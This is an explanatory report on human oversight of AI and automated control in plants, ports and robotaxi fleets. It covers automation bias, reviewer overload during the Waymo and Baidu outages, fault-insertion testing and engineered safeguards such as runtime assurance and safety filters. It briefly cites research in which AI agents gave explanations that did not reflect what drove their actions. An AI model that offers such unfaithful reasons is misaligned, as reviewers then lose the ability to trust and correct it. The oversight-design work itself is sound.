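**Automation bias** is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, regardless of experience. It adds that people may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if the system turns out to have been right.

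Repetition also makes reviewers less likely to catch errors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue" among people who supervise software agents. After enough requests, they stop paying close attention to what they approve. A shift manager who has checked a thousand berth plans and found nothing wrong has good reason to think that checking the next one is a waste of time, so the inattention isn't simply laziness.

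A person who controls a process by hand keeps track of details such as which tank will fill next and which pump has been working poorly. Someone who only approves recommendations has less reason to learn these details, and without them may not notice when a recommendation is odd.

Automatic control can also hide a developing fault. Suppose a heat exchanger is slowly clogging. The AI opens the cooling valve a little further each hour, so the temperature stays at its setpoint and the display looks normal. Once the valve is fully open, the AI can't compensate any further and the temperature starts to climb. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems monitor for unusual control movements like these, and that they fail in a way people can't overlook.

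**Using the same sensors as the AI.** In the earlier reactor example, the AI's decision to cut the cooling water would look correct to anyone who checked it on a screen fed by the same faulty sensor. Checking more carefully wouldn't help, because everything on the screen would be consistent.

People once had more independent information. The American Nuclear Society's *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation* describes how nuclear operators built their expertise partly on local indicators, vibration and sound. Bainbridge reported a suggestion to wire the main process displays directly to the instruments, so they would still work if the computer failed. For each decision, a company can list the evidence that reaches the reviewer by a route the AI doesn't use, such as a second flow meter, a camera or a call to someone standing beside the equipment. If the list is empty,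 the reviewer can catch mistakes in reasoning but probably not in the data.

### Bainbridge's argument

Designers who regard people as unreliable automate every task they can specify. This leaves people with the tasks nobody knew how to automate, which are often rare and difficult. A person usually takes over because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than average, but they have had less practice than someone who runs the process every day. (How to preserve that skill is a question for when the system is introduced.) Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

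Bainbridge writes that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task." A computer can weigh more factors than a person and do it faster, so a person can't check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. They can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear whose answer to follow when the two disagree.

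Reviewers can catch some errors by checking a result against simple facts, even when they couldn't have produced the result themselves. A shift manager doesn't need to recalculate a berth plan to see that it puts two ships in the same place. Reviewers are much less likely to notice that a plan is 8% worse than it should be, or that it will cause a shortage of trucks in five hours. Learned models make review harder than it was in 1983, because they have no written rules for the reviewer to follow.

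People may also reject automation that works, as Swissgrid found with its advisory tool. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night or the staff would switch the process to manual.

### What the experiments show

Researchers disagree mostly about the lumberjack effect ("the higher the tree, the harder it falls"). In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared degrees of automation. More automation reduced people's workload and improved performance while the automation worked. It was also associated with worse performance when the automation failed, and with poorer situation awareness, meaning people's knowledge of what was happening.

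The team ranked the results of each experiment and calculated how closely the rankings followed the degree of automation, on a scale from −1 to +1. The average was +0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after a breakdown, though the latter came from only nine experiments. Performance after a breakdown seemed to suffer most when the automation moved from analysing information to choosing the action. The figure there was −0.90, but it appears to rest on just two experiments. Laboratory evidence supports the direction of the effect fairly well, but not its size.

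Most of this work concerned people taking over a task, which is a different skill from catching a wrong recommendation. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes taking over when the AI fails from detecting its errors and from working with it so well that the pair outperforms either one alone. It treats the last aim as the most demanding. It also warns that overseers can miss errors or intervene badly, citing a 2024 meta-analysis of human-AI combinations by Vaccaro and colleagues, among other studies. The EDPS's list of flawed assumptions likewise includes the belief that a person and a machine together always do better.

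An experiment with Politecnico di Torino comes closer to the work of a chemical plant. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) put 47 graduate chemical engineering students in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. All the students had alarms and on-screen procedures. One group also had an AI panel that gave the likely cause of a problem, the steps to take and suggested control values. The students worked through three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes, including a failed pressure controller on a methanol tank and a cooling problem with too many alarms.

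Students with the AI reacted and recovered faster, followed the prescribed actions more accurately and found the work less demanding. But they scored lower on situation awareness, although the paper's abstract says awareness increased. Serious outcomes, such as a plant shutdown or an overheated reactor, were about equally common in both groups. When alarms piled up, the AI group became less accurate and reported a heavier workload.

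The researchers treated the AI's advice as optimal and measured how closely students followed it. Their results therefore show whether people can use good advice under pressure, but not whether the same people would have rejected bad advice. A company should look for this gap in any trial that a supplier offers as proof of human oversight. Trust questionnaires won't measure whether people can reject bad advice either. One student in the AI group relied on the written procedures, failed the task, and then gave the AI a higher trust score than a student who had followed its advice.

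Watkins and colleagues compared prior approval with a veto in simulated nuclear emergency procedures. The veto produced faster responses on some tasks, but it didn't reliably reduce workload and sometimes made participants feel more time pressure, particularly on simpler tasks. Participants who expected automation to be perfect had a higher workload and more variable performance. A company that replaces approvals with vetoes to relieve a busy reviewer may therefore leave the reviewer feeling just as rushed.

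### Whether students can stand in for trained operators

Fourteen of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis used students, and only three used experts. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the lumberjack effect with licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room. Situation awareness rose with more automation, although the effect predicts a fall, and the crews handled failures no worse.

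Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. The automation guided crews through procedures and never failed. The failures were in the plant, such as a valve that didn't close, and a working aid could well help people deal with those. The awareness test asked which measurements mattered, rather than what their values were at the time. Each condition also had only eight crews, which may be too few to reveal a difference. The crews' own ratings did show the predicted trend of feeling less involved as automation increased.

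The reply is convincing on the main point, because a company that wants to know whether people catch an AI's mistakes needs an experiment in which the AI makes some. It doesn't show that the laboratory results apply to licensed crews, and Wickens and colleagues call that an open question. Jamieson and Skraaning object more broadly that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that experiments on simple tasks therefore can't reliably predict performance in a real plant.

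Students can be good substitutes for trained operators in some experiments. Earlier studies in the nuclear regulator's programme found that novices and former operators reported similar workloads on simple tasks with clear rules, once researchers had reduced the number of controls on the novices' panels. Diagnosing an unfamiliar fault depends much more on knowing the plant, so a trained operator should do better at it than a student. But trained people still make mistakes. Experienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions, and Enbridge's professional staff misread their alarms. The experiments can help a site decide what to test, but they can't show how often its own reviewers catch errors.

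### Testing with inserted faults

The most direct test is to give reviewers decisions the company knows are wrong and count how many they stop. The test should also include correct decisions that look strange, because a reviewer who blocks everything unusual would otherwise get a perfect score.

| Inserted case | Example | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| Bad decision from good data | The AI reduces cooling while the reactor is heating up | Whether the reviewer compares the decision with the process |
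| Bad decision from bad data | A stuck sensor makes the same decision look right on every screen | Whether the reviewer uses independent evidence |
| Missing decision | The AI leaves a ship assigned to a berth that has closed | Whether the reviewer notices what the AI did not propose |
| Slow change | A setpoint moves a little every ten minutes for three hours | Whether the reviewer remembers where the process started |
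| Strange but correct decision | The AI sends a ship to a distant berth because a crane is about to go out for repair | How often the reviewer blocks good decisions |

Inserted faults must never reach the equipment. In advisory mode, the company can add false recommendations to the live list, as long as separate software blocks them from being carried out and a supervisor reveals each one as soon as the reviewer has answered. For closed-loop systems, a simulator or a replay of recorded plant data is safer. Each case needs a deadline from the time budget. In the reactor example, spotting the fault after 12 minutes counts as missing it.

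Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it. A short test with many errors will probably also overstate the share of errors a reviewer catches on a normal day, because people look harder when they expect an error in every ten decisions than when they expect one in every thousand.

Inserting faults only rarely makes the test more realistic, but the results take longer to collect. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 inserted faults, the measured rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. If they catch 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. At one inserted fault per shift and three shifts a day, a site would need about five weeks to collect 100 results. Even a team that catches 30 out of 30 could still be missing nearly one fault in ten.

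The company should repeat the test at four in the morning, near the end of a long shift, and while the reviewer is dealing with alarms and phone calls. Reviewers will remember cases they have seen, so each condition needs different cases of similar difficulty. If people catch 80% of faults by day and 50% at night, the company should plan the night shift around the 50% rate rather than the 65% average, or postpone decisions that can wait until morning.

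Staff should know that tests take place, but not when. They should treat every suspicious decision as real, or they may dismiss a real fault as a test. Managers shouldn't use the scores to punish people, because a reviewer who fears a bad score can improve it by blocking anything doubtful. The reviewer would then miss fewer faults but block more sound decisions.

### How many vetoes are useful

Suppose an AI system makes 2,000 decisions in an eight-hour shift, and 2 of them are wrong. A person reviews all 2,000, catches 60% of the errors and blocks 2% of the good decisions. These numbers are invented, but a reviewer with these rates wouldn't be especially careless.

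On average the person stops 1.2 wrong decisions per shift (60% of 2) and blocks 40 good ones (2% of 1,998). About 1 useful veto therefore comes with 40 mistaken ones, and 0.8 errors per shift still get through. Small changes in the assumptions have very different effects:

| Assumption changed | Useful vetoes per shift | Mistaken vetoes per shift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 40 |
| The reviewer catches 90% of errors | 1.8 | 40 |
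| The reviewer blocks only 0.2% of good decisions | 1.2 | 4 |
| The AI makes 20 errors per shift | 12 | 40 |
| The AI makes 1 error every five shifts | 0.12 | 40 |
| The reviewer sees only 100 decisions, which include 80% of the errors | 1.0 | 2 |

A better AI makes the reviewer's vetoes less useful, because there are fewer errors to find among the same number of good decisions. Training reviewers to catch more errors barely improves the ratio of correct to mistaken vetoes, while teaching them to recognise good decisions improves it a lot.

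Whether 40 mistaken vetoes are acceptable depends on how much harm they do. In the starting case, review is worthwhile only if stopping one wrong decision prevents more than about 33 times the harm a mistaken veto causes, before counting the reviewer's wages. That may be true if a veto delays a truck by ten minutes and an error sends a train away empty. It is unlikely to be true of reserve power on a grid, where blocking a good decision can cause an imbalance. Once managers notice that 97% of vetoes were wrong, they will also probably press the reviewer to use fewer, which will eliminate some useful vetoes too.

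The pace is another problem. A reviewer who checks 2,000 decisions in eight hours without a break has about 14 seconds for each. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people in four workshops 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 test answers, nearly the same pace. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the kinds of mistakes the AI tended to make, or to concentrate on borderline cases.

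The last row of the table applies the same idea. With 100 decisions to review, a person has nearly five minutes for each and may catch more than 60% of the errors among them. But the 20% of errors outside those 100 decisions never reach the reviewer. The filter that picks the 100 shouldn't rely only on the AI's confidence, because mistakes the AI was confident about would then go unreviewed. Simple independent rules may work better, such as requiring review of every decision that changes a flow by more than a tenth or affects more than five trucks.

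### Remedies

Explanations are the most common proposal. The EDPS recommends that systems give reasons for their decisions and show a confidence level. In the Torino experiment, students who found the AI easier to understand also had better situation awareness. This is a correlation, though, and the better-informed students may have understood both the plant and the AI.

An explanation can also make a bad decision more persuasive. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which AI agents gave reasons that did not reflect what had driven their actions, and in which users took fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy. The most useful explanations include a fact that the reviewer can check elsewhere. A reviewer who reads "reducing cooling because the outlet has fallen to 61°C" can check a second thermometer, while "reducing cooling to improve efficiency" gives them nothing to check. Bainbridge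 went further, suggesting that the computer should use decision methods that a person can follow and work at a speed that lets them do so. This would probably help the reviewer, but the company might lose much of the benefit it bought the system for.

**Judging first** means that the reviewer records an answer before seeing the AI's. According to Mitchell and colleagues, people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own, so hiding it at first should make the review more independent. But judging first takes more time. Bainbridge described an experiment in which people performed worse with a computer aid, because they made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

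Having the reviewer make a judgment before seeing the AI's recommendation suits a few important decisions that can wait, such as whether to take a power plant off standby for tomorrow. The reviewer may not need to work out a full answer. Writing down that the cooling flow should be between 40 and 50 litres a minute takes a few seconds, and a recommendation of 25 will stand out. This won't help if the reviewer and the AI have both relied on the same broken sensor.

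**Active roles** give the person part of the work instead of only the checking. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, found that people recovered less well from an automation failure if they had not been doing the task themselves. This supports having the control-room operator enter each setting by hand, as staff at Yokkaichi did at first. But the experiment counts against some active roles. When people and the computer generated options together, they did worse than either did alone. People also had better awareness and a lower workload when the computer chose among the options.

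An active role therefore has to involve the right part of the task, and researchers disagree about which part that is. The 2014 meta-analysis supports giving people some say in which action to take, while Endsley and Kaber's results support having them carry out the action. Mitchell and colleagues propose further measures, including deliberate pauses, rotation and training in recognising fatigue, but report no experiments of their own showing that these work. A company can compare these options at its own site by inserting similar faults with and without each one. It should keep an option only if reviewers catch more errors without blocking many more good decisions.

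## Planning for many requests for review at once

Companies tend to hire enough reviewers for ordinary days. This works when machines need review for unrelated reasons, such as an unclear camera image on one crane, because the requests are spread out over time. But a power cut, a flood or a failed data feed can leave hundreds of machines needing review within minutes. Even reviewers who are good at catching errors will then reach the machines at the back of the queue too late to help.

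### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. The driverless taxi company Waymo had cars all over the affected area. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. Sometimes a car also sends a remote worker a request for confirmation and waits for the answer before crossing, which amounts to prior approval.

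Waymo (2026) gave its fullest account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which issues permits for such services. The first signals failed around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 3 p.m. the company began calling cars back because its own buildings had lost power. At about 5 p.m. requests for confirmation rose well above normal, replies slowed, and some cars waited at dark junctions. Waymo doesn't explain the timing, though it gets dark there at about 5 p.m. in December. The company suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

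The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's 23 December blog post, *Autonomously navigating the real world*. They also made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in the affected area, including some ordinary traffic delays. Only 829 Waymo cars drove there during the outage, and one car could stop several times, so the count does not mean that 1,500 cars stalled, as some reports said. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of the stops, and people had to retrieve it after the others.

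Waymo had adopted the confirmation checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. With a much larger fleet, they produced more requests than the staff could answer.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. The suspension stopped new bookings, but cars already on the street still had to get through the junctions or find somewhere to park.

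People trying to report the problem also had to wait. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. At 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive about a car in the way of a fire engine, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). There had been a warning six months earlier, when dispatchers called the hotline five times without getting an effective response and the mayor had to step in by text.

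Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested more specifically that if a company sorts and assigns requests badly, delays can spiral beyond what a staff shortage alone would produce. Waymo has confirmed the backlog but hasn't published enough to show how much of it came from poor sorting.

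### How quickly a queue grows

Suppose 200 machines share four reviewers and each review takes about a minute, so the team can handle 240 requests an hour. On an ordinary day, each machine sends one request every two hours, or 100 an hour in total. If requests arrive at random, reviewers can start on about nine in ten immediately, and the average wait is under three seconds. From these figures, a manager might conclude that the team is too big.

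Then the power fails, and each machine sends 12 requests an hour. The team receives 2,400 requests an hour, ten times what it can handle. In the first ten minutes, 400 requests arrive and the reviewers answer 40, leaving 360. At four reviews a minute, a new request waits 90 minutes. Even if the surge ended at that moment, the reviewers could clear only 140 requests an hour from the backlog while keeping up with new ones, so the backlog would last more than two and a half hours.

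This calculation assumes that machines keep working and can have several requests open. If each machine stops until someone answers, the queue can't grow beyond 200. It levels off at about 180, and each machine works for five minutes, then waits about 45 minutes for an answer. The wait is shorter than 90 minutes, but nine-tenths of the fleet is idle at any given time.

The four reviewers fall behind long before requests reach this level, once each machine sends more than one every 50 minutes. Cutting each review to 20 seconds raises capacity to 720 reviews an hour, still less than a third of the requests arriving, and rushed reviewers will probably miss more errors.

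### What Waymo disclosed and changed

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven driverless-vehicle companies about the remote staff who help their vehicles. All seven refused to disclose how often those staff step in, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Without that number, nobody outside a company can work out how close its remote staff are to the most requests they can handle.

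Waymo told Markey in its reply that about 70 people are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars. That is roughly 43 cars per person, although not every car is on the road at once. On average a request gets an answer in "a matter of seconds", and the cars resolve most questions before anyone replies. Waymo plans its staffing from past requests, by city and time of day, and from projected trips and mileage. These records probably predict a busy Friday evening well but a citywide power cut badly. The average response time is also a poor guide to the worst evening, when, according to Waymo's filing, waits for a reply were "longer than typical".

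San Francisco's elected supervisors asked for more at a hearing on 2 March 2026. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one Waymo manager said the company can add remote staff as demand rises, but another couldn't say how many people it had added for surges. Supervisor Myrna Melgar called the support "adequate for the day-to-day" but not for disasters. According to SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority, Waymo also declined to disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity.

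Waymo has since added an internal alert that goes off when requests about dead signals suddenly increase. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests they send. At the hearing, its managers described more training for hotline staff and a triage system for operational problems.

Marking a region probably helps more than the alert, because it removes requests, while the alert only lets managers start earlier. Starting earlier still helps, since in the example managers who respond after two minutes find 72 requests in the queue, and those who respond after ten find 360.

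But both measures are designed for dead traffic signals, and the next emergencies had other causes. On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars stuck in holiday gridlock ran out of battery and blocked traffic for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). In November, the company paused its San Francisco service after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Slow remote staff may have had nothing to do with either event, but an alert that counts questions about traffic signals may not go off in a flood. The fleet has also grown to more than 4,000 cars, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company.

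### The stoppage in Wuhan

On 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis from the Chinese company Baidu stopped on the roads of Wuhan, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Police told Caixin Global (2026) that the first reports came in at 8:57 p.m. The police suspected a system failure, so too many requests for review probably didn't cause the stoppage.

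The stoppage did cause many requests for help. A passenger quoted by Information Age (2026) called customer service at 9 p.m., couldn't get through at first, and was still on an overpass surrounded by dump trucks after 10:30 p.m. Another passenger needed 30 minutes to reach anyone. A company that plans only for its machines' requests will therefore underestimate the load, because passengers, truck drivers and emergency services will also call, possibly about the same machines.

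China then suspended new permits for driverless vehicles, including permits for Baidu's competitors, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026).

### Milford Haven and the limits on alarms

Control-room operators had to deal with many alarms at once decades before control rooms had AI. On 24 July 1994, lightning started a fire at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, and disturbed several of its units. A valve stayed shut while the control system showed it as open, and liquid built up behind it. About five hours after the storm, an explosion injured 26 people. HSE's investigators found that two control-room operators had received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, about one every two and a half seconds.

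HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists the excessive number of alarms among the causes, along with screens that gave no overview of the process. It also criticises attempts to keep the unit running when staff should have shut it down. The alarms could have helped staff decide to do so, but nobody can read and interpret an alarm every few seconds while running a refinery.

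EEMUA Publication 191, a 1999 guide to alarm systems from an association of companies that use industrial equipment, gives benchmarks for how many alarms one person can handle. In steady operation, an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes is very likely to be acceptable, and more than one a minute is very likely to be unacceptable. After a major upset, fewer than 10 alarms in the first ten minutes should be manageable, and more than 100 is definitely excessive. Even if the two people at Milford Haven had split the alarms evenly, each would have been over the limit of 100.

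In the queue example, 400 requests in ten minutes come to 100 for each of the four reviewers, which is close to the rate at Milford Haven. EEMUA's benchmarks are for people who are also running a process, so staff who only answer requests can handle more. A company could still adopt the same kind of rule by measuring how many requests its reviewers can answer well in ten minutes and designing the system so that a plausible emergency produces fewer.

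Under the benchmarks, the designers of the alarm system are responsible for removing alarms that call for no action and for preventing one fault from setting off fifty alarms. A company that sets up an AI system can do the same with the system's requests for review, which usually costs less than hiring enough reviewers to handle the busiest day in a decade.

### Ways to reduce the load

The table applies five measures to the example, with 2,400 requests an hour and four reviewers. The results are calculations that a real site would have to test.

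| Measure | Effect in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Double the team to eight | After ten minutes, a new request waits 40 minutes instead of 90 | Keeping pace would take 40 reviewers |
| Give one answer per location, for 20 locations, and renew it every 15 minutes | The team does 80 reviews an hour | A wrong answer affects every machine at that location |
| Answer the most dangerous 5% first | Urgent requests wait about 30 seconds on average | The other 2,280 requests an hour compete for 120 reviews |
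| Let machines act alone in 95% of cases, within tighter limits | The team gets 120 requests an hour | Nobody checks the 95% beforehand |
| Stop 190 of the 200 machines | The remaining ten send 120 requests an hour | The stopped machines may be in the way |

Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for backup remote staff in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Reserves help with moderate surges, but they have to arrive early. If 36 more reviewers join the original four half an hour into the surge, the queue stops growing at 1,080 requests, and a new request waits 27 minutes. Reserve staff also need to know the work. Waymo certifies its people separately for each type of request, so a colleague from another department couldn't help without first being certified.

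Grouping requests works when many machines need the same fact checked. If the power is out in a district, a person can confirm that once for all the cars there. Waymo's regional marking partly serves this purpose. But some facts vary between junctions, such as whether a police officer is directing traffic, and a group answer that was right at 5:00 may be wrong at 5:10. Each group answer should therefore expire, and any machine whose sensor readings conflict with it should still be able to request a separate review.

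Ranking doesn't reduce the number of requests, and it fails if too many of them count as urgent. At Milford Haven, 87% of the alarms were labeled high priority, so the label hardly helped anyone choose which to handle first. In the example, the urgent queue starts to grow once more than a tenth of the requests are urgent.

A machine may also fail to detect that it is causing danger. A car waiting at a dark junction has no basis for marking its request as urgent unless someone reports that an ambulance is stuck behind it. During the fire on Grant Avenue in San Francisco, the city sent driverless-car companies messages to avoid the area at 5:32 and 5:37 p.m., yet at 5:53 a dispatcher was still on hold to ask Waymo to move a car. The fire and emergency departments have asked for these messages to feed directly into Waymo's software, but at the March hearing the company wouldn't commit to this.

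The order in which staff answer requests also matters because cars can block each other. Smith noticed this with some Waymo cars, so staff might have to free one particular car before the rest could move. A system that treats each car's request separately may answer the car at the back first, while it is still blocked.

Letting the machines act alone removes the human check when conditions are unusual. It makes most sense where the machines have a good record on the same task and the company can reduce the possible harm, for example by lowering their speed (automatic limits of this kind need their own design). Waymo's 7,000 crossings are some evidence that its cars could handle most dark signals alone, though a person presumably confirmed some of them. Human approval isn't always safer. Markey's report cites an official investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school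 bus after relying on wrong information from remote staff.

A company can combine these measures in a fixed order. It might group related requests first, then reserve the reviewers for urgent ones, and start withdrawing machines when the wait passes, say, two minutes. Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, describes something similar in its letter to Markey. It tracks in real time how busy its remote staff are, and can bring in more people, transfer work to another centre or reduce the number of taxis available. The letter doesn't give the workload at which Zoox takes these steps. A company should write down its own limits beforehand and let the shift supervisor act on them without asking permission, because the queue keeps growing while managers discuss what to do.

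### When stopping is unsafe

When no reviewer is available, the obvious default is to stop. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Markey that if nobody answers a truck's request, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. This is a good default if there is somewhere to pull off, because it brings the truck to a safe state, a condition in which equipment can remain without causing harm.

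A car that stops in a traffic lane hasn't reached a safe state. Videos from Wuhan showed other vehicles rear-ending stopped taxis (Wang, 2026, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*). Smith has argued for years that the industry's standard should set a minimum for what counts as a low-risk stop, which would exclude pausing in a lane where a human driver wouldn't.

Waymo's cars can pull over if they lose contact with remote staff. On 20 December, many of them presumably still had contact and were waiting for a late reply. A company therefore needs a rule for slow replies as well as for lost connections. After a set time, the machine should cancel its request and move to a safe place while it still can, because a junction that is passable at 5:05 may be jammed by 5:20.

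A stop that is safe for one machine can be dangerous when many machines stop at once. One crane that halts with its load on the ground does no harm, but if every crane halts, trucks may back up through the port gate and block the fire road. The Spanish blackout spread in a similar way, as one power plant after another disconnected to protect itself.

In a chemical plant, whether stopping is safe can depend on what stops. Shutting down the unit at Milford Haven would have been right, but stopping only the cooling pump of a hot reactor could cause an accident. For each type of machine, the company should record where it can stop, how long it can stay there and how many others can stop in the same place. The dead batteries on 4 July show why the company should record how long a machine can stay.

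San Francisco has asked state regulators to require emergency plans that match the size of each fleet, with tabletop exercises and, where a city wants them, exercises on the road. A company can rehearse before regulators require it by replaying a power cut in a simulator, with every machine requesting help at once. The normal night shift should be on duty, and someone should play the dispatcher who keeps calling the hotline. The exercise should continue until the queue is empty and every machine is working or parked somewhere safe, because in December the city received most of its complaints after the service had officially stopped.

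## Limiting what the system can do without relying on a person

Some decisions come too fast, or there are too many of them, for anyone to review. For these, the operating company has to restrict the AI system in advance. The company first defines an operating envelope, which sets the conditions under which the AI may act and the actions it may take. It then needs equipment that enforces the envelope whether or not anyone is watching.

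The chemical reactor from earlier sections shows how the main safeguards work. Suppose an AI system adjusts the reactor's cooling water every five minutes to save energy, and the reactor must stay below 100°C. The numbers are again invented.

### Limits on commands

The simplest safeguard is a fixed limit on each command. The company might let the AI set the cooling flow anywhere between 40 and 60 litres a minute, and have the plant's own controller reject anything else. The company can also limit how fast the flow changes. If the AI may move it by at most 2 litres a minute at each five-minute step, going from 50 to 40 takes at least 20 minutes, which gives the other safeguards more time to work.

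Fixed limits miss some dangerous combinations. A flow of 42 litres a minute may be plenty when the reactor runs at half capacity but far too little at full capacity, so the lower limit should rise with production. Small steps can add up, so the company may also want to cap the total change over a shift.

Limits on what the AI can do belong in equipment that it can't reprogram. If they are part of the AI's own software, a faulty update could remove them. A language-model agent's account should lack permission to send a command that would exceed a limit, because the model may fail to follow a written instruction to stay within it.

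### Checking the inputs

A command can be within its limits and still be wrong because the data behind it were wrong. Software can reject readings that are physically impossible, that jump faster than the process can change, or that have stayed exactly the same for an hour while the readings around them changed. It can also compare instruments with each other. For example, the heat the cooling water carries away should roughly match the heat the reaction produces.

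*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a building's cooling plant in which all the chillers fed one common pipe. When only one chiller was running, the temperature at its outlet should have matched the temperature in the pipe, but the sensors had drifted and the two readings often differed. When someone recalibrated the sensors, the readings jumped. A plausibility check could have compared these two readings, though only while a single chiller was running.

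The company also has to decide what the software should do when a reading fails the check. It could switch to a second sensor, repeat the last command for a few minutes or stop using the AI. Repeating the last command is fine for a truck schedule but risky for a reactor that is heating up. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight partner agencies, advises companies to set thresholds at which control returns to a system without AI.

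### Handing over to a simpler controller

In runtime assurance, a monitor watches the process and transfers control from the AI to a simple, thoroughly tested controller before the process reaches a limit. This makes it possible to use an AI that is too complex to verify, because safety depends on the monitor, the switch and the simple controller.

The idea is older than learned controllers. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a briefing by Tim Roxey and a group of equipment suppliers, reports that engineers upgrading nuclear plants in the 1990s found the new software too large to verify mathematically. For some systems whose failure could be catastrophic, engineers later wrapped the ordinary control devices in a simple logic device that they could test completely.

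The monitor has to switch to the backup controller early enough to keep the reactor within its temperature limit. Suppose the limit is 100°C, the reactor can heat up by at most 2°C a minute, the monitor checks once a minute, and the backup controller's valve takes three minutes to have an effect. In the worst case, the temperature crosses the switching point just after a check and keeps rising for four minutes, or 8°C, so the monitor has to switch at 92°C or lower. If the AI's commands could heat the reactor by 5°C a minute, the switching point would have to be 80°C or lower. Limiting how fast the AI can raise the temperature therefore lets it run the reactor closer to the limit.

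The backup controller must also be able to recover from any state the AI might leave the reactor in. If the AI is allowed to turn off the second cooling pump, engineers should test the backup with that pump off. Control shouldn't return to the AI as soon as the temperature drops to 91.9°C, or the two controllers may keep trading control.

### Filtering unsafe actions

A safety filter leaves the AI in control and changes only the commands that would be unsafe. It needs a measure of how much room is left, which engineers usually write as h(x), where x is the current state of the process. For the reactor, h is 100 minus the temperature, so it is 10 at 90°C and negative above 100°C. The filter also needs a model, f, that predicts the next state if the equipment carries out command u. It allows the command only if

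h(f(x, u)) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(x), where 0 < γ ≤ 1.

One command may use up at most a fraction γ of the remaining room before the limit. With γ at 0.2 and a limit of 100°C, a reactor at 90°C may reach 92°C at the next step, but a reactor at 98°C may reach only 98.4°C. A process that starts within the limit and always meets this condition can never cross the limit. Engineers call h a control barrier function.

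When the AI's command fails the test, the filter replaces it with the closest command that passes. *Toward Multiphysics-Informed Machine Learning for Sustainable Data Center Operations* (2025) describes a version for cooling, in which thermodynamic models form a safety layer around a learned controller. The layer solves a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve quickly.

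Developers can penalise unsafe actions during training, in the hope that the controller learns to avoid them, or use a filter to correct the actions it chooses. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, cites research in which correcting the actions led to far fewer temperature violations than penalising them. The controller with the filter had also learned by imitation beforehand, which may explain some of the difference.

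The mathematical guarantee holds only if the model's predictions are right and an allowed command always exists. Engineers can leave a margin for prediction errors. If the model may be wrong by 1°C, then at 98°C the filter should allow only commands predicted to bring the temperature to 97.4°C or less, so the reactor has to start cooling. If even full cooling can't achieve that, the filter blocks every command and has to hand over to something that can stop the reaction.

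### Safety instrumented systems

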